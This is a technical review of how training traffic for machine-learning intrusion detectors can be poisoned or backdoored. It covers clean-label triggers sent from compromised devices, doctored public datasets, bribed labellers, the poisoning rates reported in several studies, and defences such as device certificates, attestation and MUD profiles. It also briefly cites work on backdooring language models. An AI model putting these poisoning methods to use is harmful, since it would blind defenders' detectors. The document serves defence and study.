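# Trust and provenance of training data for machine-learning security systems that learn from network traffic

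## Training traffic and the ways an attacker can enter it

An intrusion detector flags malicious activity on a computer network. One common kind compares traffic with a database of signatures, which are patterns that analysts have drawn from known attacks. Its main drawback, as Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, is that it misses new malicious activity and even variants of known activity. To get around this, developers can use machine learning to build a statistical model of harmless or harmful traffic from a large quantity of recorded traffic, or records derived from it. This material is the training traffic, and anyone who can influence it can influence what the detector later flags. Some of it may come from outside parties, or from devices that an attacker owns or has broken into, so the operator, the organisation that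 trains the detector and relies on its alerts, has to decide which of it to trust.

### From packets to a model

Suppose a security camera in an office exchanges 20 packets with a cloud server while uploading a short clip. A sensor on the office network copies the packets as they pass and stores them in a capture file, usually in PCAP format.

A monitoring program then reduces the 20 packets to one flow, a summary of the connection. The flow contains the start time, the addresses and ports at both ends, the duration (1.8 seconds), the traffic sent by the camera (12 packets, 9,400 bytes), the traffic returned by the server (8 packets, 1,100 bytes) and a note that the connection closed normally. Zeek, a widely used network monitor, writes records of this form to its connection log, *conn.log*. Its manual gives the example of a real web request whose ten packets became a single log entry. The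 internet standard IPFIX, as quoted in *Improving Network Flow Definition and Applicability* (2018), defines a flow more generally as a set of packets that pass an "Observation Point" during a certain time interval and share common properties. A flow therefore always describes traffic observed by one sensor at one place.

The next step is feature extraction, in which software computes numbers or categories, called features, from the traffic and gives them to the model. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) groups each internal address's connections by 30-second window and destination port, then computes counts, sums, minimums and maximums for each group. If the camera made two more uploads in the same window, of 2,000 and 600 bytes, the model would receive only one row for all three connections. That row would include the number of connections (three),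 the total bytes sent (12,000), and the sizes of the smallest and largest uploads (600 and 9,400 bytes).

Finally, an analyst or an automatic rule labels the row, in this case as "benign". The training program works through perhaps 10,000 such rows and adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Once the detector is in service, new traffic goes through the same steps except labeling, and the model predicts the label.

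An outsider can send packets but cannot write a value directly into a row of the training data, and so has to produce traffic from which the feature extractor will compute that value. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, identify this as the main difference from attacks on image classifiers, where an attacker can change pixels directly. Severi and colleagues add that such an attacker can insert traffic but cannot change or remove what others send, and that the inserted traffic must follow protocol rules. None of these limits applies to an attacker who can write to the stored files.

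### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

The detector in the example is a classifier, so the camera's row needed a label. A classifier learns from traffic marked benign or malicious and sorts new traffic into those two groups. An anomaly detector instead models traffic that its developers presume to be normal, and raises an alarm when new traffic departs from that model.

Biggio and colleagues describe how operators usually train anomaly detectors. Operators collect unlabelled traffic while the network is running, assume that it is normal, and repeat the collection periodically because normal traffic changes. They may first use a signature-based detector to remove known attacks. Any of an attacker's traffic that remains is treated as normal, and each retraining gives the attacker another chance to insert some.

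*DÏoT* (2018), an anomaly detector for Internet-of-Things (IoT) devices such as cameras and smart plugs, relies on the assumption that devices are benign when they first join the network, so that the initial training traffic is legitimate. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who later compromises a device without being detected could poison the retraining. The assumption seems reasonable for a new camera from a reputable manufacturer. It is much weaker for a network that has been running for years, and it fails if the attacker supplied the camera.

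Classifiers are vulnerable in a different way because they need many labelled examples of attacks. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that good labelled data is scarce and that even a military security centre may have to train on external datasets. Several of the researchers work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

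### Where training traffic comes from

A source is any device, sensor, organisation or dataset publisher whose traffic enters the training set. An operator knows the traffic it captures on its own network best. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) argues for using such traffic on grounds of accuracy, because traffic results from complex interactions between protocols and local conditions that only collection inside that network reflects properly. An operator that captures its own traffic also knows who ran the sensor, but may not know who controls the devices the sensor monitors.

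Public datasets fill the gap in attack examples. Høyheim and colleagues used one with about 1.9 million flows, some 60,000 of them malicious. The malicious flows came from attacks simulated eight times on a small enterprise network. Simulated attacks are comparatively easy to label because the people who run them know when they took place. The origin of data in commercial and shared feeds is harder to trace, because a subscriber deals with one supplier, who may pass on material from thousands of contributors with whom the subscriber has no contact.

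Customer telemetry is the data a security vendor's products send back from the networks they protect. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical reason for vendors to pool it. A simple sensor or smart plug produces so little traffic that a model trained in one home would take a long time to become stable. In the paper's federated learning system, a gateway in each home trains a model on local traffic and sends only the model to a central server, which averages the models it receives. This protects the residents' privacy, but it also means that the server's operator never sees the traffic the detector has learned from.

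All of this training traffic ultimately comes from individual devices, and a single device can be enough to matter. Chathoth and Lee gave their simulated attacker the traffic of just one of the nine devices in a public IoT dataset. A row of training traffic can have several sources at once (a camera, the gateway that recorded it, the vendor that pooled it), and trusting the vendor is not a reason to trust the camera.

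### Poisoning, backdoors and clean labels

Poisoning means altering or adding training data to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers used fake flows to mislead a program that generated signatures for computer worms. That attack degraded the whole system. Such damage usually shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy, so an operator has a fair chance of noticing it.

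A backdoor is narrower. It is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present (Vassilev and colleagues call the trigger a "backdoor pattern"). Suppose the attacker owns one of the cameras in the earlier example, and it contributes 100 of the 10,000 training rows. The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker altered or supplied, is 1%. In each of the 100 rows, the camera works normally but adds a harmless timing pattern to its traffic that no other device shows. An analyst correctly labels the rows benign.

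In the training data, the quirk appears in 100 benign rows and no malicious ones, so the model may learn to treat it as a sign that traffic is benign. Months later, the attacker breaks into another machine and sends attack traffic with the same quirk added. If the model classifies 90 out of 100 such malicious samples as benign, the attack success rate is 90%. The model still classifies traffic without the quirk correctly, so a routine accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem.

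This is clean-label poisoning. Every record keeps its correct label, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack. If the attacker had instead put the quirk on malicious rows and had them marked benign, a careful reviewer could find the 100 wrong labels. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but they are more realistic because they assume less about the attacker's access.

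A backdoor requires the attacker to reach the training data and, later, the traffic that the finished model examines. Reaching the model's inputs can be an obstacle in attacks on image classifiers, but a network intruder does so almost automatically because the malicious traffic is the intruder's own. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports working backdoors at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, far below 1%.

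### Four ways in

Editing stored data gives an attacker the most freedom. Somebody with write access to the capture files or the feature rows can add, change or delete records, including those of other people's devices. The edits can look normal. Chathoth and Lee inserted packets into existing capture files, and Wireshark, a standard packet inspection program, issued no warnings about them.

An attacker can corrupt the labels without changing the traffic. *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (2023) simulates a dishonest participant in a shared training scheme. The researchers found the most common source port among the malicious packets, port 23, and relabelled every packet from that port in one participant's data as benign. The packets were genuine, so inspecting the traffic alone would not have revealed the attack. An attacker who is not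 a participant could infiltrate or bribe an outside company that labels data for a fee, as Høyheim and colleagues mention. They also describe a case with no dishonest labeller, in which an operator's own cleaning and labelling process wrongly marks records that contain the trigger as benign.

An attacker can publish a poisoned dataset without any access to the operator. The attacker can upload it to a popular hosting site (Høyheim and colleagues name Zenodo and Kaggle) and wait for somebody to train on it, or host a doctored copy of a well-known dataset at another address and pass it off as the original. The operator then adds the poisoned data to its own training set, and the attacker may not know in advance who the victims will be.

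The remaining way in is to send real traffic from a device that the attacker controls. Nguyen and colleagues studied this attack on federated detectors in homes. Their attacker compromises IoT devices, or connects new ones, and has them send small amounts of malware traffic while they keep working normally. The gateway is uncompromised and works correctly. It records the traffic, treats it as normal and trains on it, so the resulting model accepts that malware traffic as normal. The attacker has to keep the malicious share low enough that the current model does not detect and exclude it. This is not strictly clean-label poisoning, because the malware packets are wrongly presumed normal. Traffic from the camera with the harmless quirk enters by the same route, but its labels are true.

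Earlier poisoning attacks on federated systems often required the attacker to take over a gateway. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their attack is more practical because gateways are better secured than the devices behind them. That seems right, but their evidence comes from experiments on recorded datasets. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. The documented cases they list involve a chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal, but no detector trained on network traffic. Each of those systems kept learning from what strangers sent it, as many anomaly detectors do to stay current.

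### Three questions inside the word "trusted"

Writers on this subject often call data or its source "trusted" and leave it there. The word runs together three questions that need different evidence:

- Did the data come from the stated source?
- Is it unchanged since a stated moment?
- Was the source itself free of the attacker's influence?

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Integrity means that the data has not changed since a stated moment. The choice of moment matters because a checksum computed after an edit will match the edited file.

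The literature blurs these meanings. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (2024), a proposal for feeding private data such as health records into models, defines integrity as proof that data are authentic, and then explains authentic as coming from "trustworthy" sources, which covers all three questions with one term. Chathoth and Lee assume that the victim takes its malicious samples "from trusted sources, ensuring data integrity". A reputable source does not ensure that nobody altered the data on the way, and unaltered delivery tells the operator nothing about who controlled the source. The ways in fail different questions:

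| Way in | From the stated source? | Unchanged since? | Source free of the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing stored traffic or finished labels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bribing the people who label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Posting a doctored copy of a known dataset | No | Yes, since the attacker posted it | No |
| Publishing a tainted dataset under one's own name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sending real traffic from a controlled device | Yes | Yes | No |

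Good records help with the two left-hand columns. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) describes provenance as a graph linking a finished model to the datasets, software and earlier models behind it, which an investigator can follow in either direction. In the office example, the graph would trace the detector back to the camera, the gateway and the hour of capture. A digital signature from the gateway could show that the file is exactly the one it recorded. But if the attacker controlled the camera at that hour, the graph and the signature would both be correct and the 100 poisoned rows would still be in the training set.

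## Estimating how much control an attacker needs

The office camera in the earlier example supplied 1% of the training rows. Whether that is enough to plant a backdoor depends on the detector, its features and how freely the attacker can shape the traffic. Three experiments on intrusion detectors produced backdoors at poisoning rates between 0.001% and 2%. Much of this two-thousandfold difference comes from what the researchers allowed their simulated attackers to do.

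### One device in nine

In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee assumed a limited attacker who could contribute only benign traffic and could not change any label. The attacker knew which features the detector used but nothing about the model's design or training. The victim collected its attack samples from other sources.

The IoT data contained more than 7 million packets from nine devices. In most tests, the researchers altered only one device's traffic, adding bursts of extra packets to its benign recordings. They then computed 115 features, mostly running statistics about the traffic between pairs of addresses, and trained a neural network on them. They measured the attack success rate on malicious traffic with the same pattern, including traffic from other devices.

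At a poisoning rate of 2%, the backdoor worked well for three of the four types of attack. For comparison, Chathoth and Lee simulated an attacker who uses no trigger but relabels malicious training samples as benign until the detector lets all such attacks through.

| Attack type in the IoT data | Backdoor success at 2% | Labels to change for 100% success without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (bombarding a device with random or malformed input) | 0.92 | 15% |
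| ARP (misdirecting traffic on a local network) | 0.98 | 40% |
| Wiretapping | 0.95 | 35% |
| Mirai (malware that recruits devices into a botnet) | 0.39 | 80% |

Chathoth and Lee suspect that the attack did badly on Mirai because the dataset is small and spread over many devices, so each device contributed few packets. It is hard to be sure, because their explanation is about a single device, but they label the 0.39 result "All IP", which suggests that they altered traffic from every address.

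Success was 0.72 against a detector for the combined IoT attacks. This is probably a better guide for operators than the figures above 0.9, since few operators run a detector for only one kind of attack. On a second dataset, from a pump's industrial control system, success at 2% ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across four attack types.

The backdoor needed much less control than relabelling (2% against 35% for wiretapping, for example), but the comparison is uneven because the two attackers had different tasks. Without a trigger, the false labels have to outweigh all the correctly labelled examples of the same attack, and the relabelling attacker had to reach 100% success. The backdoor could fall a little short of that, and it relied on a pattern that honest traffic hardly ever contains. The advantage of relabelling is that the finished detector misses the attack even without a trigger.

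Chathoth and Lee also found that poisoned data had little effect until the poisoning rate passed a threshold, and that a trigger lowered that threshold. Halving an attacker's share of the data might therefore stop the attack altogether or make no difference.

### Added connections and edited features

Severi and colleagues gave their attacker more knowledge. The attacker had a sample of labelled traffic resembling the victim's and, in some tests, could query the detector to find out which features influenced it most. On average, an attacker who estimated the important features from the sample alone did just as well as one who queried the detector.

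The main dataset came from a university network and contained about 9 million connections, including some from the Neris botnet. The attacker added connections to benign traffic and left the labels unchanged. Against gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees that correct one another's errors, the attack success rate was as high as 0.7 at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 0.95 at 1%. A neural network was more resistant, with success rates from about 0.4 to just over 0.7 depending on which of three triggers the attacker used, one of which imitated normal traffic.

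Severi and colleagues found that the detectors still worked on clean traffic. The detectors' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, changed by less than 0.04 on average.

The attack was much weaker when the researchers replaced the detector's counts and sums with features from an auto-encoder. An auto-encoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, and the detector's neural network received the compressed version. At a poisoning rate of 1%, success fell to 0.07. The attacker had to poison 10% of the training set to reach 0.63.

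A design decision that may have nothing to do with security can therefore change how much control an attacker needs by a factor of roughly ten. This evidence is too weak to justify treating auto-encoders as a defence, because the attacker chose the trigger using a method developed for the simpler features. An attacker who knew about the auto-encoder might do better.

The lowest rates come from Spelter and colleagues, who used a public dataset with more than 80 features per flow and a neural network with five hidden layers. They assumed an attacker with limited control over the training data and no view of the model's internals. But in the experiments they changed the computed features of finished flow records, such as durations and the gaps between packets. An outsider who can only send packets cannot do this directly.

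Their headline figure of 0.001% needs some care. For brute-force attacks, in which an intruder guesses passwords, they give exact results for a single detector at several rates:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.28 |
| 0.002% | 0.79 |
| 0.005% | 1.00 |

At 0.001%, the detector still caught most of the brute-force traffic that carried the trigger. But the attack was nearly always successful at very low rates when it altered certain timing features, or two packet-rate features together. The headline figure therefore holds for some features, but 0.005% is a safer estimate for a backdoor that works reliably. In the tests that altered two features, accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 0.97.

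### Why the rates are hard to compare

The experiments behind the 2%, 0.1% and 0.001% figures differ in too many ways to show that attacks have become steadily more efficient.

| Study | What the attacker knew | What the researchers altered | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chathoth and Lee | The features in use, but nothing about the model | Packets in recorded traffic | Unchanged |
| Severi and colleagues | A sample of similar labelled traffic and, in some tests, the detector's answers | Connections added to benign traffic | Unchanged |
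| Spelter and colleagues | Nothing about the model's internals | Features in finished flow records | The paper does not say |

The lowest rate is for the attacker with the most freedom. An attacker who can edit a finished record can give one feature an extreme value without changing the others. An attacker who has to send packets changes several features at once, and the feature extractor may average the result with harmless traffic from the same device. The missing information about labels also makes it unclear whether this was clean-label poisoning.

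The percentages also measure different things. Spelter and colleagues count flows. In their main experiments, Severi and colleagues count rows that each combine up to 30 seconds of connections, so a single poisoned row can contain many added connections. Chathoth and Lee's 2% is the share of the training set that came from the altered recording, in which they added packets next to only about a fifth of the original packets.

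Even the success rates have different denominators. Severi and colleagues count only malicious samples that a clean detector would have caught, so every detection failure they report is due to the poisoning. Chathoth and Lee count every malicious sample with the trigger, which may include some that a clean detector would have missed anyway. The effect on the success rates is probably small because the detectors are so accurate.

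Each group also tested its own range of rates. Chathoth and Lee mostly worked between 0.5% and 10%, and Severi and colleagues started at 0.1%. Neither group showed that its attack fails at 0.01%, so the lowest rates at which their attacks succeeded may not be the minimum an attacker needs.

An operator should probably assume that an intruder who can write to stored feature records needs only a few thousandths of a percent. Attacks that only send traffic have been demonstrated at rates from 0.1% to 2%, though the real minimum could be lower. All three studies used recorded datasets, and none tested an attack by planting a device in a working network and waiting for the operator to retrain.

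### From percentages to flows

Suppose an operator trains a detector on 10 million flows, collected over 30 days from nine equally active devices. Each device supplies about 1.1 million flows, or 11% of the training set. Poisoning 0.001% of the set takes 100 flows. An attacker who controls one device would need to poison roughly one in every 11,000 of its flows, which is three or four a day.

The same arithmetic works for the other rates. For each rate, the last column below gives the number of equally active devices at which one device supplies exactly that share of the training set.

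| Poisoning rate | Flows out of 10 million | Share of one device's flows, with nine devices | Devices at which one supplies this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.009% | 100,000 |
| 0.005% | 500 | 0.045% | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 200,000 | 18% | 50 |
| 15% | 1,500,000 | More than it supplies | 6 or 7 |

The bottom row shows the easiest relabelling attack that Chathoth and Lee tested. A device that supplies 11% of the data could not carry it out, even if every one of its flows were false. For the 2% backdoor, an attacker would need less than a fifth of the same device's traffic. An operator who considered only relabelling attacks might therefore wrongly decide that one compromised device in nine is tolerable.

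A camera can produce far more traffic than a smart plug, so the operator has to count each device's flows instead of assuming equal shares. The attacker can increase a device's share by making it send more traffic, although a sudden rise might attract attention. Devices can also share an owner or a supplier. If one manufacturer made six of the nine devices and an attacker controls its software updates, the relevant share is 67%.

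The poisoned share of the training data is more or less the right measure for a relabelling attack, because the false examples compete with honest examples of the same attack, and adding honest ones weakens the false ones. It may not be the right measure for a backdoor, because honest traffic rarely contains the trigger. If the operator adds another 10 million clean flows, the poisoning rate halves, but none of the new flows shows the trigger in an attack, so the model's only evidence about the trigger is still the original 100 poisoned flows.

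However, training programs don't always learn from rare patterns. Some decision trees don't create rules that cover only a handful of rows. An operator may also train on a random sample to save time, and a 1% sample of the 10 million flows would contain, on average, only one of the 100 poisoned flows.

The traffic experiments can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned flows or their share of the dataset. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned flows fixed and vary the amount of clean traffic. The three groups varied the poisoning rate within a given dataset, so the number and the share rose together. The Mirai result is slight evidence that the number matters, because the attack was weaker on a smaller dataset at the same nominal rate of 2%. However, Mirai traffic differs from the other attacks in more than its volume.

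The evidence is better for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Until someone runs the equivalent experiment on intrusion detectors, an operator should record both figures for each source and not rely on dilution for protection. A percentage alone can also be misleading in small datasets. In one test by Severi and colleagues, on a classifier that distinguished chat traffic from video, 0.1% of the training set would have been a single row.

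### Attack traffic in the "normal" data

Anomaly detectors need a separate estimate because attack traffic in their training data can do damage without any trigger, whether an attacker put it there or it came from a careless export of old data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using data from a water-treatment testbed. The data consists of process measurements rather than packets, but the same types of detector can also work on traffic features.

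The dataset had about 450,000 samples with 44 features each, and roughly 12% came from attacks. The researchers trained eleven detectors on normal samples, then retrained them on contaminated data. The contamination consisted of random attack samples, the attack samples closest to the average normal state, or random noise added to normal samples. It ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. For most of the detectors, 1% was about 2,800 samples before any subsampling. The researchers never tampered with the test data.

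Noise made little difference. Random attack samples ruined some detectors at 1% and barely affected others:

| Detector | How it judges a new sample | F1, clean training data | F1, with 1% random attack samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based detector | Angles to 10 nearby training samples | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training sample | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded its neighbourhood is | 0.88 | 0.40 |
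| Sequence auto-encoder | How well a network reconstructs a series of 30 samples | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Principal component analysis | Fit to the main patterns in the whole dataset | 0.81 | At least 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The nearest-neighbour detector did so badly because it raises an alarm when a new sample is far from everything in the training data. Once that data contains some attack samples, a similar attack has close neighbours and looks normal. Principal component analysis instead summarises the whole dataset, and a few thousand samples among hundreds of thousands hardly change the summary.

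The collapse may be so large partly because of how the researchers divided the data. For ten of the eleven detectors they split the samples at random, and Ozbek and colleagues point out that this can put measurements from adjacent moments into both training and test data. Some inserted samples may therefore have been almost identical to the attacks in the test. An attacker who contaminated the training data in March and attacked in a different way in June would probably benefit less.

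Contamination did not reduce the isolation forest's performance, but the detector missed 42% of attacks even with clean training data. Ozbek and colleagues favour principal component analysis and a one-class support vector machine, another detector that contamination affected little, as a compromise between accuracy, robustness and computing requirements. They caution that they tested only one dataset and did not tune all the detectors equally.

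Samples chosen at random often did more harm than samples chosen for their resemblance to normal operation, especially at low rates. Inserting random samples takes no skill, and an engineer could cause much the same effect by forgetting to remove an attack period from an archive. A test on clean, labelled data would reveal the damage, but the operator may not notice it if the same mistake has contaminated the test data.

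### Incidents outside the laboratory

The best-documented case in a neighbouring field concerns VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies obtain samples. It appears in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a summary of the catalogue entry, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples in a short time.

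AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that reproduces the case, adds that all the samples had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants, some of which would not run. The text that first introduced the case to the catalogue, *added VirusTotal case-study*, records that several security vendors nevertheless began to classify them as ransomware.

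This is good evidence that a stranger can use a shared feed to influence what security companies treat as malicious, but weaker evidence that a model was poisoned. The case text mentions affected "ML model(s)" without naming any, and gives no measurements of a model before and after the attack. The known effect was that vendors flagged broken files as dangerous, whereas a backdoor would have let dangerous files through.

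Securelist, a research site run by the security company Kaspersky, describes how advanced spam groups tried to mislead Google's spam classifier by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". They needed only a way to report mistakes, which any user of the service has. An operator who retrains an intrusion detector on customers' "false alarm" reports gives those customers similar power over the labels. Securelist does not report how much the classifier's decisions changed.

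Neither case involves network traffic or shows how often data poisoning occurs. One widely available figure appears to give a frequency. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote in its October 2025 guidance on AI supply chains that research had found "around 25% of organisations" to be victims of AI data poisoning, but it did not name the research.

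The source is very probably a survey commissioned by IO, a compliance software company formerly called ISMS.online. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) gives the result as 26%. The headline of IO's (2025) press release describes one in four organisations falling "victim to AI data poisoning", which is close to the agency's wording. The attribution is an inference from the strong match in year, figure and language.

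Between July 23 and August 7, 2025, the polling firm Censuswide asked 3,001 security managers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, what types of security incident their business had experienced in the previous 12 months. About 26% reported AI data poisoning, compared with 19% for ransomware and 30% for phishing.

This ranking is hard to believe. Ransomware is obvious because it locks files and comes with a demand for money. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, and finding one requires access to the training data or specialised tests of the model. Many organisations buy their AI systems and have neither. The question did not require confirmation, so respondents could easily have counted poor-quality data, a manipulated chatbot or a suspicion as poisoning.

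Other answers in the same survey raise similar doubts. Muncaster reports that 71% of the organisations had been fined within a year for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* (DSIT and Home Office, 2025) found that 43% of UK businesses had experienced any breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Businesses with a security manager, like those in the survey Muncaster describes, are likely to be larger and to notice more attacks, but it still seems unlikely that regulators fined seven in ten of them.

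The Australian Signals Directorate revised its guidance in March 2026, with seven agencies from other countries as co-publishers, and now says only that "several organisations" had been victims. The agency may not have meant this as a retraction, since it also replaced the percentages in two other survey findings, changing 65% to "the majority" and 13% to "several organisations".

Even if the 26% figure were sound, it would be of little use for estimating the risk to an intrusion detector. Muncaster attributes the attacks to the growth of home-built systems that use language models, and the survey included no questions about network traffic.

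## Checking who produced and captured the traffic

Nobody has reliable figures for how often attackers poison training traffic, so an operator must judge each source on its own evidence. Much of that evidence is lost unless the operator collects it as devices join the network and send packets. For the office camera, the operator would want to know which device sent the 20 packets, what software it was running, whether that camera model has any reason to contact that server, and whether the traffic recording is accurate and unchanged.

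### Device identity

A network address is weak evidence of identity, because each device writes the source address into its own packets. IEEE's *Secure Device Identity* (2018), a standard known as 802.1AR, sets out a stronger method. The manufacturer stores a globally unique identity in each device and protects it from modification. A network administrator can then add local identities, which nobody can feasibly forge or move to another device without a private key. A device presents its identity as a certificate, a signed statement that links the device to its key.

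When the camera joins the office network using the 802.1X protocol, the switch or access point passes the camera's certificate to an authentication server. The server checks who signed the certificate, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether the camera holds the matching private key. Passing these checks proves that the device holds a key registered by the manufacturer or administrator, but proves nothing about its software.

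The server makes this check when the device joins, but the training traffic is what the device sends afterwards. Devices may forge source addresses, as Lear, Droms and Romascanu point out in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (2019), so the network also has to link later packets to the device that authenticated. On wired links, the MACsec protocol can do this by adding a cryptographic check to each frame, and Wi-Fi encryption can do something similar. Without such protection, another device could send packets using the camera's address, and the feature extractor would count them as the camera's.

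According to *Closing the Loop* (Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay, 2026), enterprise networks already use 802.1X widely. *FIDEM* (Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2026) reports that few consumer IoT devices support 802.1AR, which uses built-in certificates, because certificates are large for such small devices, take computing power to process and need managing for as long as the device is in use.

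Most home networks use one password for all their devices, as Fagan, Marron and colleagues (2025) note in *Trusted Internet of Things (IoT) Device Network-Layer Onboarding and Lifecycle Management*, so the network checks only whether a device has the password. A security vendor that pools customer telemetry may therefore be able to identify the gateway in each home but not the devices behind it. Fagan and colleagues demonstrate five automated systems for giving each device its own credentials, because doing this by hand is slow and error-prone.

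An operator that uses certificates also has to run the authentication server and keep its list of revoked certificates up to date. Korkmaz and colleagues found in their laboratory that reloading the configuration of FreeRADIUS, a common authentication server, did not refresh the list, so the server kept accepting a revoked certificate until they restarted it.

### Evidence of the device's software

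Remote attestation is a procedure by which a device gives another computer evidence of the software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general design, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. For the camera, it could work like this:

1. When the camera starts, code in its read-only memory computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system.
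2. The bootloader computes a hash of the operating system's core before starting it.
3. A server called the verifier sends the camera an unpredictable number. The camera signs this number together with the hashes, which prevents it from reusing an old answer.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values for genuine software and passes its result to the system that decides whether to trust the camera.

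A pass proves that the measured software matched the reference values when the camera measured it, which could have been at startup, weeks before the verifier asked for evidence. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that even when measurements are fresh, a device's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence. Malware that enters a running camera and stays in memory could leave every startup hash correct. More frequent checks would shorten the gap between measurements, but they wouldn't detect the malware if the camera never measures the memory it occupies.

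Secure attestation typically requires expensive hardware and uses a lot of energy for a small device. In *FIDEM*, Lotto and colleagues consider it impractical for the constrained devices they study. It is more likely to be practical for gateways and traffic sensors, which are fewer and usually more powerful.

### Declared behaviour

The Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) standard lets a manufacturer list the connections a device needs. Lear and colleagues give the example of a light bulb that has to reach one control service but has no reason to contact a printer or a refrigerator. The manufacturer publishes the list of permitted connections as a signed file on the web. When the bulb joins a network, it sends the file's address, and a program called a MUD manager downloads the file, checks the signature and turns the contents into filtering rules.

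An operator could use the same rules to sort training traffic, setting aside any undeclared connection until an analyst has explained it. A pass would show only that the device used a permitted protocol and port to reach a permitted destination. The rules do not cover packet timing, so if the camera added its harmless timing pattern to uploads to its usual server, as in the earlier example, those uploads would pass. Lear and colleagues write that MUD primarily addresses "threats to the device rather than the device as a threat".

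A compromised device can also give the network the address of the wrong file. Most implementations let a device send its file's address in an ordinary, unauthenticated request to join the network. A compromised camera can therefore send the address of another product's correctly signed file, which grants broader permissions. The standard includes a safer method that puts the address in the device's certificate, but Lotto and colleagues know of no available implementation that supports it. They also point out that a compromised device can authenticate with its real credentials and then give the address of another product's file.

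The FIDEM system makes a device prove cryptographically that it is entitled to the file that sets its permissions. In tests on two small commercial boards, this added about 5 milliseconds to the normal procedure for joining the network. FIDEM would limit a compromised camera to its own permissions, though the attacker could still misuse those.

The main practical obstacle is that most IoT manufacturers do not publish MUD files, according to a 2020 survey that Korkmaz and colleagues cite. Operators can generate a profile from observed traffic instead, but Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues (2026) note in *From Source Code to Network Profile* that one tool for this, MudGee, needs four to six months of recordings. It may still miss rare events, such as the connections a device makes after a failure. If an attacker compromised the device before the recording started, the profile may permit the malicious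 connections too. Training an anomaly detector on traffic that the operator only assumes is normal has the same weakness.

Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues propose generating the profile from the device's source code, which avoids the long wait, but usually only the manufacturer has access to that code. They tested their tool on a Linux code repository containing three common network programs, so it is unclear how well it would handle a camera's complete firmware.

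### An independent capture point

A device that records its own traffic can leave packets out or make them up, so the operator needs a sensor at a point the device does not control. The sensor can receive traffic from a network tap, which is hardware that copies everything crossing a cable, or from a mirror port, which is a switch port set to send out copies of other ports' traffic. A mirror port costs little if the switch already has the feature, but a busy switch may drop some of the copies. An organisation with an intrusion detector usually has a sensor already, because the detector needs traffic to inspect.

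A sensor's location affects which traffic it captures and how well its records distinguish devices. A sensor at the office's internet connection would miss an exchange between the camera and a nearby printer. It might also record many devices under one address if the router translates addresses. A sensor at the nearest switch can record which port each packet came from, and a device can't change its port by writing a false address. On Wi-Fi, the operator can use the authentication records. The server that Korkmaz and colleagues built stores each session's hardware address, session number and access point, which would help an investigator match flows to authenticated devices.

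If the sensor is trustworthy, its recording proves that the packets crossed the network at that point, but it does not show why the device sent them. An intruder who takes over the sensor can falsify the record of every device's traffic at once, so the sensor is the best place to spend money on attestation.

Birkholz and colleagues give another reason to keep the capture device on the operator's own premises. Someone who physically possesses a device can attack it in ways a remote intruder can't, so an operator may reasonably trust a device in its own building but not one somebody else owns. When a vendor collects telemetry from homes, the gateway is independent of the cameras behind it but not of the customer, who can open the gateway up.

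### Hashing, signing and timestamping the capture

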